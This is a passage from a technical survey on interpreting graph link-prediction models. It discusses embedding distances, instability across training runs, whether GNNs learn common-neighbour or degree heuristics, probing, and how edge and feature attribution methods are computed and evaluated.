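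Distances between node embeddings don't depend on the choice of axes, because rotation preserves them. In *Interpreting Node Embedding Distances Through n-order Proximity Neighbourhoods*, Shakespeare and Roth (2024) tested whether the distance between two embeddings reveals how close the nodes were in the original graph. They used two networks of artists from the streaming service Deezer, in which edges join artists who appear in the same playlists or listening sessions. They sorted pairs of artists by the strength of their connection, both direct and through other artists, and checked whether each level of strength had its own range of embedding distances.

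Matrix factorisation by singular value decomposition (SVD) had the most readable distances on five of the six comparisons. For artists who appear alongside similar other artists, it scored 0.80 and 0.77 on the two networks, against 0.58 and 0.46 for DeepWalk, where higher scores mean that the ranges overlap less. Part of this lead comes from how the study measures this kind of closeness. It uses the cosine between two artists' rows in the co-occurrence table, and with the study's scaling, the cosine between two SVD embeddings equals the cosine between the same rows in a smoothed version of that table.

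Interpreting distances doesn't change the embeddings, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. Choosing SVD because its distances are interpretable might reduce accuracy, but Shakespeare and Roth didn't compare how well the methods predict links.

### Variation between training runs

Training the same model twice usually produces different embeddings, because training starts from random values and uses random samples. The effect on an explanation depends on how the two runs differ.

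| Difference between the runs | Link scores | Cosines within one table | What a given dimension holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of all vectors | same | same | different |
| New order of the dimensions | same | same | same, under a different number |
| Rescaling of a dimension in one table, with the reverse in the other | same | different | same, on a different scale |
| Different fit to the data | different | different | usually different |

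The differences in the first three rows don't change predictions, though they can mislead someone who reads the embeddings directly. The difference in the last row does change predictions. For example, the tiny predictor gives u and v a score of 2.4, while the version with vectors at 120 degrees gives them −0.5, so no rotation could turn one into the other. An analyst can therefore tell the cases apart by comparing scores before comparing coordinates.

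In *Predictive Multiplicity of Knowledge Graph Embeddings in Link Prediction*, Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2024) studied how often runs of similar accuracy disagree. Predictive multiplicity means that models perform almost equally well overall but give conflicting answers to individual queries. In their example, two models each name the right supplier for one of two companies, so both are 50% accurate, but they recommend different suppliers.

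For each kind of model, they took the best version they could find and retrained it with new random seeds. They kept the runs whose hit rate (the share of test queries with the right answer among the top K candidates) was within 0.01 of the original's. They counted a query as conflicting if the original had the right answer in the top K and any of these runs didn't, or vice versa. Across six kinds of model and four benchmarks, 8% to 39% of the test queries were conflicting.

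High accuracy limits this sort of conflict. Two models can only disagree about a right answer if one of them misses it, so the share of disagreements can't exceed the sum of their miss rates. If the original finds 90% of the right answers and the other model is at most one percentage point worse, they can disagree on at most 21% of the queries.

But this limit doesn't cover the other candidates on the list. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) compared whole lists, since a service may show all ten candidates to a user or add them to the graph. The study trained seven kinds of model on up to three knowledge graphs, with five seeds each. On FB15k-237, a benchmark of general facts, RotatE (a model that represents each relation as a rotation) had an average accuracy of 0.288 with a standard deviation of 0.001. Yet two runs shared an average of only 4.3 of their top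 ten candidates. For nearly a quarter of the queries, no candidate appeared in the top ten of all five runs, and 54 of the 40,932 queries had the same top ten in every run.

TransE was much more stable, with nearly eight of ten candidates shared between runs. For most of the other models, the top candidate differed between runs in about 40% of cases or more. A model's most accurate settings were not consistently more stable than those with middling accuracy.

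The study also varied the sources of randomness one at a time: the starting values, the order of the training facts, the sampled false facts, and dropout, which switches off random entries during training. Each caused about as much instability as all of them together. Switching to a different graphics card with the same seeds had a similar effect. A developer who fixes the random seed may therefore still fail to reproduce a ranking on another machine.

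To compare the embeddings themselves, Méroué and colleagues counted shared nearest neighbours, which rotation doesn't affect. On average, two DistMult runs on FB15k-237 shared 5.6 of an entity's ten nearest neighbours. Some of this difference could be harmless. In DistMult, doubling one dimension for every entity and dividing that dimension's relation weights by four can change which entities are closest without changing any scores. The study doesn't measure how much of the difference comes from such rescaling. Rescaling can't explain the differences between the ranked lists, which depend only on the scores.

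An explanation of why one fact reached the top ten may therefore hold for one training run but not for another that the developer would consider just as good. Changing the architecture can matter more, since two architectures can learn opposite effects for the same feature. An analyst who wants to explain the data rather than one trained model should at least check that the explanation holds across several runs.

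Voting across the runs makes the predictions more stable. The most effective voting method that Zhu and colleagues tried, using ten models, reduced conflicts by 66% to 78%. Méroué and colleagues, who combined five models and compared whole lists, found that voting helped every kind of model but left some instability. Voting also requires training several models, and it can't be applied to the models' neighbourhoods in embedding space. A combined ranking comes from several embeddings whose axes need not correspond, so it gives an analyst no single set of dimensions to interpret.

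## Does the model rely on common neighbours, degree or another known measure?

An analyst who can't give the dimensions a meaning can try describing the whole model in one sentence, such as "it predicts links between nodes that share neighbours". Users could understand this description and check it against a list of friends. It is exactly true of a predictor that sums perpendicular node vectors. For most other trained models it is a hypothesis with alternatives, such as "it predicts links between nodes that have many neighbours".

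### What a small subgraph contains

Zhang and Chen give a theoretical reason to expect a graph neural network to learn such measures. For any two nodes, the subgraph of all nodes within h steps of either, with the edges among them, contains everything needed to compute any measure that depends only on nodes and edges up to h steps away. One step is enough for common neighbours and two for Adamic–Adar.

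Some measures use the entire graph. The Katz index adds up all the walks between two nodes and gives short ones more weight:

Katz(u, v) = β · (walks of length 1) + β² · (walks of length 2) + β³ · (walks of length 3) + …

Each shared neighbour is a walk of length 2. A node outside the subgraph is at least h + 1 steps from both u and v, so a walk through it takes at least 2h + 2 steps. The subgraph therefore contains every shorter walk. The longer ones add little if β is small. If no node has more than d neighbours, there are at most dˡ walks of length l between two nodes, so the missing walks add at most

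(βd)^(2h+2) / (1 − βd), as long as βd is below 1.

Zhang and Chen mention 0.0005 as a typical value of β. With d = 100 and a radius of two steps, the missing walks add at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. A single shared neighbour adds 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, about 15 times that maximum.

Similar results hold for SimRank and rooted PageRank. SimRank treats two nodes as similar if their neighbours are similar. Rooted PageRank is the chance of finding a random walker at v if the walker starts at u and keeps returning there. The guarantee for rooted PageRank is weaker. If the walker moves on with probability 0.85 and otherwise returns to u, the bound on the error at a radius of two is about 0.38, for a quantity that can't exceed 1. The approximation may be much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

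These proofs concern what information the subgraph contains, not how a network uses it. Zhang and Chen note that the features SEAL learns may be completely different from the existing measures.

### A ring of six nodes

Many graph neural networks can't represent the number of common neighbours. For example, nodes 1 to 6 could be joined in a ring, in that order. They have no features, so they all start with the same value, 1. If the encoder adds up the neighbours' values, every node has 2 after one round and 4 after two. Trained weights and nonlinearities don't help, because they do the same thing to every node. A predictor that scores a pair from its two node values therefore gives nodes 1 and 3, which share a neighbour, the same score as nodes 1 and 4, which share none.

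All six embeddings are therefore equal, and any decoder gives all 15 pairs the same score. The model can't rank nodes 1 and 3, which share node 2 as a neighbour, above or below nodes 1 and 4, which share none. It also can't distinguish the six existing edges from the nine non-edges.

*Bridging Theory and Practice in Link Representation with Graph Neural Networks* (Lachi, Ferrini and colleagues, 2025) proves a general limit on models that only combine separate embeddings of the two end nodes. If one symmetry of the graph maps u to u′ and another maps v to v′, such a model must give (u, v) and (u′, v′) the same representation, even if no single symmetry maps one pair to the other. A more powerful encoder has the same limit if it respects the graph's symmetries.

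SEAL avoids this because its labels record each node's distances to the two members of the pair. When the pair is 1 and 3, node 2 gets the label (1, 1). When the pair is 1 and 4, every other node gets (1, 2) or (2, 1), so the network receives different inputs for the two pairs.

Other models keep the ordinary encoder and give the decoder extra information about the pair. NCN adds the sum of the shared neighbours' embeddings. On the ring, this sum is one embedding for nodes 1 and 3 and zero for nodes 1 and 4. ELPH adds estimated counts of the nodes at each combination of distances from u and v, and BUDDY is a version of ELPH that computes these counts in advance to save memory. Neo-GNN learns a value for each node from that node's edges and uses it to weight the overlap between the two neighbourhoods.

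The random vectors of Dong and colleagues also work, giving nodes 1 and 3 an average score of 1 and nodes 1 and 4 an average score of 0. With 1,024 numbers per vector, the standard deviations are only about 0.05 and 0.06. But pairs in identical positions, such as 1 and 3 or 2 and 4, now get slightly different scores.

Lachi and colleagues tested these models on 1,400 small, highly symmetric graphs. Each graph contained two pairs of nodes that differed in structure but had end nodes that a standard network could not distinguish. They trained each model to separate the two pairs and counted how often it succeeded. The standard networks never succeeded, while BUDDY succeeded 45% of the time, ELPH 62%, Neo-GNN and NCN 75%, and SEAL 97%.

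Real graphs are usually less symmetric, especially if the nodes have features. Lachi and colleagues use a measure of symmetry that is 1 for the ring and close to 0 if nearly every node is distinguishable. The citation graph Cora has a symmetry of 0.02. The standard graph auto-encoder scored 18.32 on it and SEAL scored 10.67, with the score again based on the rank of the true edge. On the graph GRQ, which has a symmetry of 0.30, SEAL scored 56.72 and the best standard network 6.89. So a model that can represent common neighbours doesn't always predict better than one that can't.

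### Do networks learn to count?

A model can tell two pairs of nodes apart without counting anything. Liang, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can GNNs Learn Link Heuristics?* that most graph neural networks are bad at counting common neighbours because they average over each node's neighbourhood. Four neighbours with values 10, 3, 2 and 1 have the same average as five neighbours with values 4, 6, 4, 3 and 3, so the number of neighbours is lost. Taking a maximum or a weighted average also loses it. They argue that this affects SEAL too, although its labels may partly survive the averaging.

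The argument doesn't apply to an encoder that adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours, as the tiny predictor's does, because a sum grows with the number of neighbours. The answer therefore depends on how the encoder combines those vectors, which the term "graph neural network" doesn't specify.

Liang and colleagues also compared models on four large benchmarks. One model received only known measures of the node pair, such as the number of common neighbours, each converted into a trained vector. It beat, on all four benchmarks, a network that received only node features. Combining the two gave the best results on a co-authorship graph and a large citation graph.

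This suggests that the network had missed something useful in the known measures. The missing information may not have been the number of common neighbours, because the best combined models also received the length of the shortest path between the nodes. The comparison also doesn't show what the network used instead.

On the two densest graphs, the best model used a learned vector for each node and none of the known measures. Liang and colleagues suggest that each vector can record its node's neighbours, and that a dense graph provides more training examples for this. If they are right, these models may be better described as memorising links than as applying any formula.

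### Degree and the benchmark

The simplest predictor based on degree multiplies the two nodes' numbers of neighbours. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa et al., 2025) compared 27 models on 95 real networks and found that this product does surprisingly well on the standard test. It scored a true edge above a random non-edge 94% of the time on a network of scientific citations, 93% on a protein network and 99% on a drug network. On networks where degrees vary a lot, the product even beat BUDDY.

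Part of this success comes from how researchers choose the test pairs. Suppose a graph has 100 nodes with 90 neighbours each and 900 nodes with 10 each. Each group has 9,000 edge ends, so half of them belong to the well-connected nodes, but a randomly chosen node is well connected only a tenth of the time. Even if the edges are otherwise random, the degree product ranks a true edge above a random non-edge about 80% of the time (with ties counted as half).

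Aiyappa and colleagues propose drawing the nodes for non-edges in proportion to their degree. In the example, this reduces the product's success rate to 50%, the same as chance. The correction doesn't remove every effect of degree, because the product will still do better than chance if well-connected nodes link to one another more often than their degrees alone would produce.

The bias also makes the standard test a poor guide to practical use. On about 70% of the networks, more than 60% of the test's top models were not among the best at recommending connections for a given node. Training with the corrected non-edges made the embeddings match the graph's communities better for every graph neural network that Aiyappa and colleagues tried.

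These results don't establish that any particular model uses degree, because a model could match the product's score by using some other property that well-connected nodes tend to have.

Degree also depends on whether the edge being predicted stays in the graph. If it does, the degree of a node with one other neighbour doubles, while that of a node with 100 others rises by only 1%. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in link prediction with graph neural networks*, find that leaving the edge in disproportionately affects performance on low-degree nodes.

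Douglas and colleagues (2021) asked a similar question about knowledge-graph embeddings and distinguished three things that a model could learn. It could learn patterns among the relations, for example that people usually have the nationality of the country where they were born. It could ignore the relations' names and learn only which entities are well connected to each other. Or it could ignore the connections and learn which answers are frequent for each relation. On artificial graphs, they found that models can learn the patterns, but that unrelated edges make this harder.

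TWIG, a small neural network, uses the structure of a knowledge graph to predict how well an embedding of that graph will perform. This is evidence that structure affects performance, but it doesn't show that the embedding computes the same structural measures. An entity with many facts appears in more training examples, so a model may rank its links well whatever information it uses.

### A shortcut in the training batches

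Sometimes a model depends on something that isn't a graph measure. In *Mini-Batch Class Composition Bias in Link Prediction*, Maguire and Dasmahapatra (2026) gave several popular link predictors that performed well a batch containing only true edges. Most rejected about half of the edges.

The suggested cause is batch normalisation, a step in the decoder that subtracts the batch average from each value and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a value inside the model is 1 for edges and 0 for non-edges. If a share s of the batch are edges, normalisation changes the 1 to √((1 − s)/s). An edge therefore gets 1 in a batch that is half edges, 3 in a batch with 10% edges and 0.33 in a batch with 90%. Training batches are normally about half edges, so the model can learn to treat anything above the batch average as an edge. In a batch containing only edges, many must fall below the average.

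A pair's score then depends partly on the other pairs in the same batch. However, the derivation assumes that an earlier part of the model already separates edges from non-edges. The shortcut can explain where the model sets the threshold between "edge" and "non-edge", but not how it ranks pairs within a batch.

Maguire and Dasmahapatra then retrained the models with a random share of edges in each batch, so that the average was no longer a reliable guide. A standard graph neural network's Hits@100 fell from 42.0 to 16.4 on a co-authorship benchmark but barely changed on Cora, from 83.9 to 83.5. NCN improved from 76.0 to 82.3 on the CS graph.

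The retraining also changed what the models represented. On CS, a measure of how clearly the standard network's last hidden layer separated the nodes' classes rose from 0.18 to 0.86. The same architecture can evidently learn different things from the same graph, depending on how the developer assembles the batches. But random batches may also make learning noisier, which could explain some of the drop in accuracy.

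### Reading measures off hidden states

An analyst can also train a probe, a small and usually linear model, to predict a measure such as degree from the link predictor's hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information about that measure.

Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024), in *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, tried this on networks that classify whole graphs rather than predict links. They made 2,000 artificial graphs and trained the networks to recognise those that contained both a three-by-three grid and a "house", a square with a triangle on top. The grid contains four squares (cycles of four nodes) and the house contains one. The rest of each graph was random and contained no squares, so a network could solve the task by checking for five squares.

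The best network classified every test graph correctly. In a layer just after node pooling, a linear probe predicted the number of squares with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues take this as evidence that the network relies on squares. But the probe predicted the number of triangles almost as well, with an R² of 0.89, although the network didn't need triangles for the task. One layer later, the R² had fallen to 0.11 for triangles but was still 0.88 for squares.

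There is another way to get the same result. Let G be 1 if the graph contains a grid and H be 1 if it contains a house. Then

number of squares = 4G + H, and number of triangles = H.

A linear probe can predict both numbers from any network that detects the two shapes, even if the network does no counting. The probe can't distinguish such a network from one that counts squares.

A probe can also pick up information from how the analyst arranges the hidden states. In a second experiment, on molecules, probes recovered the number of atoms almost perfectly from the layers before pooling. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues had lined up the node vectors and filled the unused places with zeros, so a probe could infer the number of atoms from the zeros alone. Running the same probe on an untrained network would help show how much of a result comes from training.

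Even without such problems, a model may encode a property that it doesn't use. Suppose the tiny predictor has one-hot vectors. The embedding of u has a 1 for each of u's neighbours, so its entries add up to u's degree, and a linear probe could recover the degree perfectly. But the score counts only shared neighbours. If u makes a friend who doesn't know v, u's degree rises by 1 and the score stays the same. Across many pairs, the score would probably still correlate with degree, because people with more friends tend to share more of them.

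### Changing one measure at a time

To find out whether a model uses common neighbours or degree, an analyst can change one and keep the other fixed. Replacing a shared neighbour of u with an unshared one lowers the number of common neighbours but leaves u's degree the same. Adding an unshared neighbour raises u's degree without changing the number of common neighbours.

In the tiny predictor with its original vectors, u has edges to p and q, and v has edges to q and r. Let s be a node with vector (0, 1) and no edge to v.

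| Edit | Common neighbours | Product of degrees | Tiny predictor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Replace u's edge to q with one to s | 0 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Add an edge from u to s | 1 | 6 | 4.2 |

Removing the only shared neighbour does not change the score, while increasing u's degree raises it a lot. For this pair and this choice of s, the model behaves more like the degree product than like a count of common neighbours. However, if s had the vector (1, 0), the replacement would lower the score to 1.2. An analyst would have to repeat the edits with many pairs and replacement nodes before saying what the model does in general.

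With more rounds of message passing, the degrees of q and s can matter too. The analyst can keep them fixed by moving one of s's other edges to q at the same time. It also helps to choose edits that produce neighbourhoods like those in the training data. Otherwise, the score may change simply because the model was not trained on graphs like the edited one.

Editing the hidden states instead of the graph is less reliable. In the one-hot model, subtracting the average entry from every entry of an embedding removes the sum that a probe would use to read off the degree. This lowers the score by

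(degree of u × degree of v) / (number of nodes).

After the edit, the score for two people with 20 and 30 friends in a network of 1,000 falls by 0.6. The edit changes the entries that record individual neighbours as well as degree, so the fall alone doesn't show that the model uses degree.

Models that look up stored embeddings need a different test, since editing the graph after training doesn't change their scores. An analyst can make many edits of one kind, retrain the model, and compare the change in scores with the variation between ordinary training runs. This tests whether the training procedure responds to the measure, but doesn't show that the finished model computes it.

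## Can a prediction be credited to particular edges and features?

An attribution method assigns each edge and each feature a number for how much of one prediction's score comes from it. An analyst can use such a method even if they can't describe the whole model in one sentence.

We can work out these numbers by hand for the tiny predictor. Its score of 2.4 is the sum of three terms: 0.6 for p with q, 1.0 for q with itself, and 0.8 for q with r. Deleting the edge u–q removes the last two terms, so the score falls by 1.8. The table compares these drops with the edge scores from three other methods.

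| Edge | Drop if deleted | Gain if added to an empty graph | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u–q | 1.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| u–p | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| v–q | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| v–r | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 4.8 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The drops in score from deleting each edge separately add up to twice the score, because every term needs two edges and disappears if we delete either. For the same reason, adding a single edge to an empty graph doesn't change the score. The gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change in an edge's weight, is also zero for an empty graph.

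Shapley values, which come from game theory, are computed by adding the edges one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the increase that each edge brings. The 1.0 for the shared neighbour q goes to whichever of u–q and v–q is added second, so each gets 0.5 on average. Integrated gradients instead strengthens all the edges together, from 0 to 1, and adds up their effects along the way. The effect of u–q grows steadily from 0 to 1.8, so its average is 0.9.

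All four columns are correct, but they measure different things. Removing the friendship between u and q would cause a drop of 1.8. The 0.9 is a share of the total, and nothing in the model makes it the right share. Adding u's edges before v's would credit all 2.4 to v's edges, and the opposite order would credit it all to u's. The 1.0 has no uniquely correct split between the two edges, just as a rectangle's area has none between its width and height. An equal split is a reasonable convention, but the only complete description is that the two edges together add 1.0.

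Shapley values and integrated gradients agree here, but they can differ. In the version of the tiny predictor with a threshold, in which u also has an edge to s, the score is 0.64 and falls to 0 if we delete any one of u–q, u–s, v–q and v–r. Shapley values give each of these edges 0.16, while integrated gradients gives 0.14 to each of the two edges to q and 0.18 to each of the other two. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a more extreme case. If a function returns the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, integrated gradients credits only the first input, while Shapley values split the credit equally. They say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

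### How three methods compute their numbers

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients. The analyst chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and the method computes

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ on the straight line from x′ to x,

where F is the model's output and x the actual input. In practice, this takes between 20 and 300 evaluations of the model. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. The gradient at x alone can miss an important input, because the output may have levelled off. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but its gradient at 2 is zero.

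Analysts must choose the baseline carefully in link prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with an output near zero. The empty graph meets this condition for the tiny predictor's raw score, but applying σ turns that score into a probability of 0.5. The attributions for the probability of 0.92 therefore add up to only 0.42. Zero is a neutral value for a word feature because it means the word is absent. A user's age has no neutral value, so its attribution depends on whether the analyst compares the user with a newborn or with the average member.

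Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the score to the inputs. At each layer, it divides each unit's share of the score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. A small constant, ε, prevents division by numbers close to zero.

In the tiny predictor, LRP starts with the two products, 0.96 and 1.44. The first entry of u's embedding is 1.6, of which 1 comes from p and 0.6 from q, so the 0.96 splits into 0.6 for u–p and 0.36 for u–q. The second entry comes entirely from q, so u–q also gets the 1.44, for a total of 1.8. The edges of v get nothing because this rule treats v's embedding as a fixed set of weights. If we instead give half of each product to each side, the results match the Shapley values, so the rule for products is another convention. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different attributions to two networks that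 compute the same function. That is a serious defect in an input-level account, which should depend only on how the score responds to the inputs.

GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to preserve the prediction. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, describe these steps:

1. Take all the edges that can affect the prediction and give each a weight between 0 and 1, called its mask.
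2. Run the trained model on the weighted graph and compute −log of the probability it gives to its original prediction.
3. Add a penalty for the total weight, and another that pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.
4. Adjust the mask by gradient descent, leaving the model's parameters alone, and repeat.
5. Discard the edges with low weights and present the rest as the explanation.

A second mask covers the features. GNNExplainer replaces hidden features with values drawn from the data, because a feature can matter even when its value is close to zero. To explain a predicted link, Ying and colleagues learn a mask for each of the two nodes it connects.

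The edges an analyst would report as important depend on the penalty. Suppose we allow only weights of 0 and 1 in the tiny predictor and apply a fixed penalty per edge. At a penalty of 0.05, the best explanation includes all four edges. At 0.1 it leaves out u–p, at 0.17 it includes only the two edges to the shared neighbour, and at 0.2 it is empty.

### Comparing explanations with a known answer

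Most tests of these methods use models that classify nodes or whole graphs. Borile and colleagues tested them and deconvolution on link predictors. Deconvolution sends a signal backwards through the network to find the inputs that activate it most.

Borile and colleagues use a five-node example where the correct signs of the attributions are known. Nodes a and b have a score of 0.71. Deleting a–x lowers the score to 0.51, deleting a–y raises it to 0.86, and deleting a–z leaves it unchanged, so the attribution should be positive for a–x, negative for a–y and zero for a–z. Integrated gradients gave this pattern, and deconvolution and LRP gave similar results. GNNExplainer can't show that a–y lowers the score, because its masks are never negative.

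Even here, the expected answer depends on the convention. The Shapley values are 0.23, −0.25 and 0.02. The neutral edge gets the 0.02 because it affects the score when a–x or a–y is missing. The three values add up to zero because the score is 0.71 both with all three edges and with none.

The study then used two kinds of artificial graph with known rules for forming links. In a stochastic block model, a link should exist between nodes in the same block. In a Watts–Strogatz graph, a link should exist if it completes a triangle. Borile and colleagues gave each node a one-hot vector, trained the models, and counted an edge as important if it fitted the rule. They measured sensitivity, the share of important edges that a method found, and specificity, the share of unimportant edges that it left out.

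On the block model, GNNExplainer had the best specificity but poor sensitivity, because it returns few edges and a block contains many. On the Watts–Strogatz graphs, where only a few edges matter, it did about as well as the other methods.

This comparison assumes that the model learned the rule that generated the graph. A model might instead recognise a block from three or four of its edges and ignore the rest. An explainer that correctly returned only those edges would have low sensitivity. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer raised this kind of objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), which Borile and colleagues cite.

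The same problem affects the best-known test of GNNExplainer. Ying and colleagues attached house-shaped groups of five nodes to random graphs and trained a network to recognise each node's position in a house. They checked whether the explanations contained the house's edges. Across four artificial datasets of this general kind, GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than the alternatives. But *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the house's square or triangle alone predicts the answer nearly as well. A network could therefore ignore part of the house, in which case a faithful explanation would leave that part out. *Zorro* (2021) calls the lack of a true explanation a dilemma with no clear solution, since there is no direct way to learn what a trained model relied on.

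### Inserting and deleting edges

Borile and colleagues tested the explanations on real graphs by changing the inputs. They sorted the edges or features by attribution, then either deleted them or added them to an empty input in that order. If the ranking is good, the output should change quickly.

In the tiny predictor, integrated gradients ranks the edges u–q, v–q, v–r, u–p. Adding them in this order leaves the score at 0 after the first edge, then raises it to 1.0, 1.8 and 2.4. Deleting them in the same order lowers the score from 2.4 to 0.6 and then to 0. The last two deletions don't change it, so the deletion test doesn't show whether those two edges are in the right order.

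An area score summarises each curve by comparing it with the average curve for random orders. A score of 0 means no better than random, 1 is the maximum, and negative scores are worse than random. Each cell in the table gives the median insertion score, then the median deletion score. These can't be compared with each other because they are divided by different areas. All the results are for GIN, a graph neural network that adds up the vectors of each node's neighbours, with a dot-product decoder.

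| Method | Cora edges | Cora features | PubMed edges | PubMed features | Drug edges | Drug features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.13 / 0.08 | 0.86 / 0.11 | 0.28 / 0.03 | 0.68 / 0.05 | 0.93 / 0.22 | 0.71 / 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 / 0.23 | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.89 / 0.26 | 0.92 / 0.26 | 0.96 / 0.43 | 0.88 / 0.19 |
| Deconvolution | 0.67 / 0.23 | 0.70 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.24 | 0.65 / 0.12 | 0.92 / 0.38 | −0.12 / 0.01 |
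| LRP | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.03 / −0.11 | 0.13 / −0.36 | −0.10 / 0.23 | −0.04 / 0.03 |

Integrated gradients had or tied for the best score in every column, while LRP was often no better than random. Part of integrated gradients' lead may come from the insertion test, because the test starts from an empty input, which is also the method's usual baseline. Scores varied a lot between predictions, with standard deviations mostly between 0.1 and 0.4. Borile and colleagues also point out that GNNExplainer's results depend strongly on its settings.

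A good ranking of edges could help most on the drug graph, which has 1,514 drugs and 48,514 interactions, so a drug has 64 neighbours on average. An expert can't review all of them, but a high edge score means that a short list preserves most of the prediction. The feature scores for this graph are less useful. The dataset has no descriptions of the drugs, so the study used 128 numbers per drug from node2vec, a random-walk embedding method. Even a perfectly accurate ranking of these features would be hard to interpret, because nobody can say what each number represents.

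### What it means to remove an edge

A deletion can also lower a score simply because the resulting graph differs from the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem for images in 2017 and cited it as a reason to judge attribution methods by axioms rather than by experiments. Link predictors may be robust to a few deletions, especially if their developers hid some edges during training. But an insertion test begins with an almost empty graph, which is unlike anything in the training data.

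One response is to retrain the model on the edited graphs, as *GInX-Eval* (2023) does. The inputs then resemble the training data, but retraining produces a different model. If that model still predicts well without u–q, it may have learned to use another edge, and the original model could still depend on u–q. For features, *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, describes a test that keeps the original model. The test fixes the features in the explanation, varies the others, and averages the results.

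Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, point out that "deleting an edge" can mean two things. The analyst can take the edge out of the graph, which changes the nodes' degrees, or keep the edge and block the message that passes along it. The two give the same result in the tiny predictor, which adds up the neighbours' vectors, but not in the five-node example, which averages them. If a–y is taken out, the model averages over the two remaining neighbours, and the score is 0.86. If only its message is blocked, the model still divides the sum of the two remaining vectors by three, and the score is 0.83.

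They built two versions of integrated gradients for edges, one for each meaning, and tested both rankings with both kinds of removal. The models classified whole graphs from nine datasets. For GIN, the two kinds of removal gave the same results, as the theory predicts. They also tested 11 combinations of a dataset with a network that scales by degree or uses learned attention weights. In ten of these, the comparison between the two rankings depended on the kind of removal. In nine, each ranking did better on the kind of removal it was built for. When they repeated the comparison with GNNExplainer, this happened in only four of the 11. Restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph also often gave a quite different ranking.

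A benchmark can therefore favour a method only because both use the same kind of removal. This shouldn't affect the table above, which is for GIN, but it could affect other comparisons. Di Mauro and colleagues don't claim that either kind is correct. Removing the edge better fits a user's question about what would happen without a friendship. An analyst who wants to know which messages the network uses may prefer to block messages instead.

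High scores on such tests also don't guarantee a good explanation. Di Mauro and colleagues cite two papers by Azzolin and colleagues. The 2025 paper shows that different measures of faithfulness aren't interchangeable, and the 2026 paper constructs explanations that score well without explaining the model.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) offers some evidence for removal tests. On three datasets with known answers, the tests ranked explainers in much the same order as the answers did, although those answers describe the data rather than the model. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) uses removal scores only to compare methods under the same procedure, which seems the safest way to use the table above. The table supports choosing integrated gradients over LRP for those models, but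 not treating 0.72 as the degree to which an explanation is true.

### The same task, different explanations

Borile and colleagues also compared GIN with Kipf and Welling's variational graph auto-encoder (VGAE), which scales by degree. On Cora, VGAE had a 95.2% chance of scoring a true edge above a non-edge, compared with 90.4% for GIN. Ranking edges by attribution gave consistently better area scores than a random order for GIN, but almost no improvement for VGAE.

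They suggest that VGAE gets most of its signal from the words in the papers, while GIN also uses the citations. If so, two models with similar accuracy use different inputs, and an explanation of one would mislead a user of the other. But a low area score could also mean that the attribution method failed on VGAE, or that so many edges carry the same information that their order hardly matters. A simpler check would be to delete all the edges and see whether VGAE's scores barely change, which would support the idea that it relies mostly on the words.

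The quality of explanations also depends on the decoder. It dropped sharply for every method when Borile and colleagues replaced the dot product with the cosine of the angle between the embeddings. We can see why in the tiny predictor, where the cosine between u's and v's embeddings is 0.71. Weakening all four edges equally shortens both embeddings but doesn't change their directions, so the cosine stays at 0.71. The positive and negative effects of the edges therefore cancel at every step of integrated gradients, and the method can't divide the 0.71 among them.

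GNNExplainer has a different problem with cosines, because removing information can make two nodes more alike. In the five-node example, hiding the second feature leaves both embeddings pointing in the same direction, and the score rises from 0.71 to 1. A search for the highest score will therefore hide as much as possible. In the study, GNNExplainer rated no edges or features as important when the decoder used a cosine.

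### The effect of a feature's value

Attributions don't show what would happen if a feature had a different value. Kaczyńska, Sienkiewicz and Ślęzak (2025), in *Accumulated Local Effects and Graph Neural Networks for link prediction*, adapt a method that draws this as a curve. To find the effect of age, for example, the analyst divides the range of ages into intervals. For users in the interval from 30 to 35, the analyst sets their age to 30, computes their link probabilities with a sample of other users, sets their age to 35, and computes them again. The average difference is the local effect. Adding up these effects from the lowest age gives the curve:

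effect(x) = Σ average [ p(upper end) − p(lower end) ], summed over the intervals up to x.

Each step changes a person's age by only a few years, so the method never scores an 80-year-old whose other features are typical of a student. The method changes only one of the two nodes in each pair.

An analyst can change all the rows in an interval of an ordinary data table at once, but doing the same with the nodes of a graph can distort the result. Suppose a node's embedding is its own feature plus the sum of its neighbours' features. Raising the node's feature by 0.1 raises its embedding by 0.1, but if the analyst also raises a neighbour's feature by 0.1, the embedding rises by 0.2. The exact version of the method avoids this by changing one node at a time, which takes much longer.

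Kaczyńska and colleagues compared the two versions on artificial graphs in which the probability of a link was (x_u + x_v + 2)/4, where x_u and x_v are the values of a single feature at the two nodes. The fast version's error grew as they changed more nodes at once, while the exact version stayed accurate.

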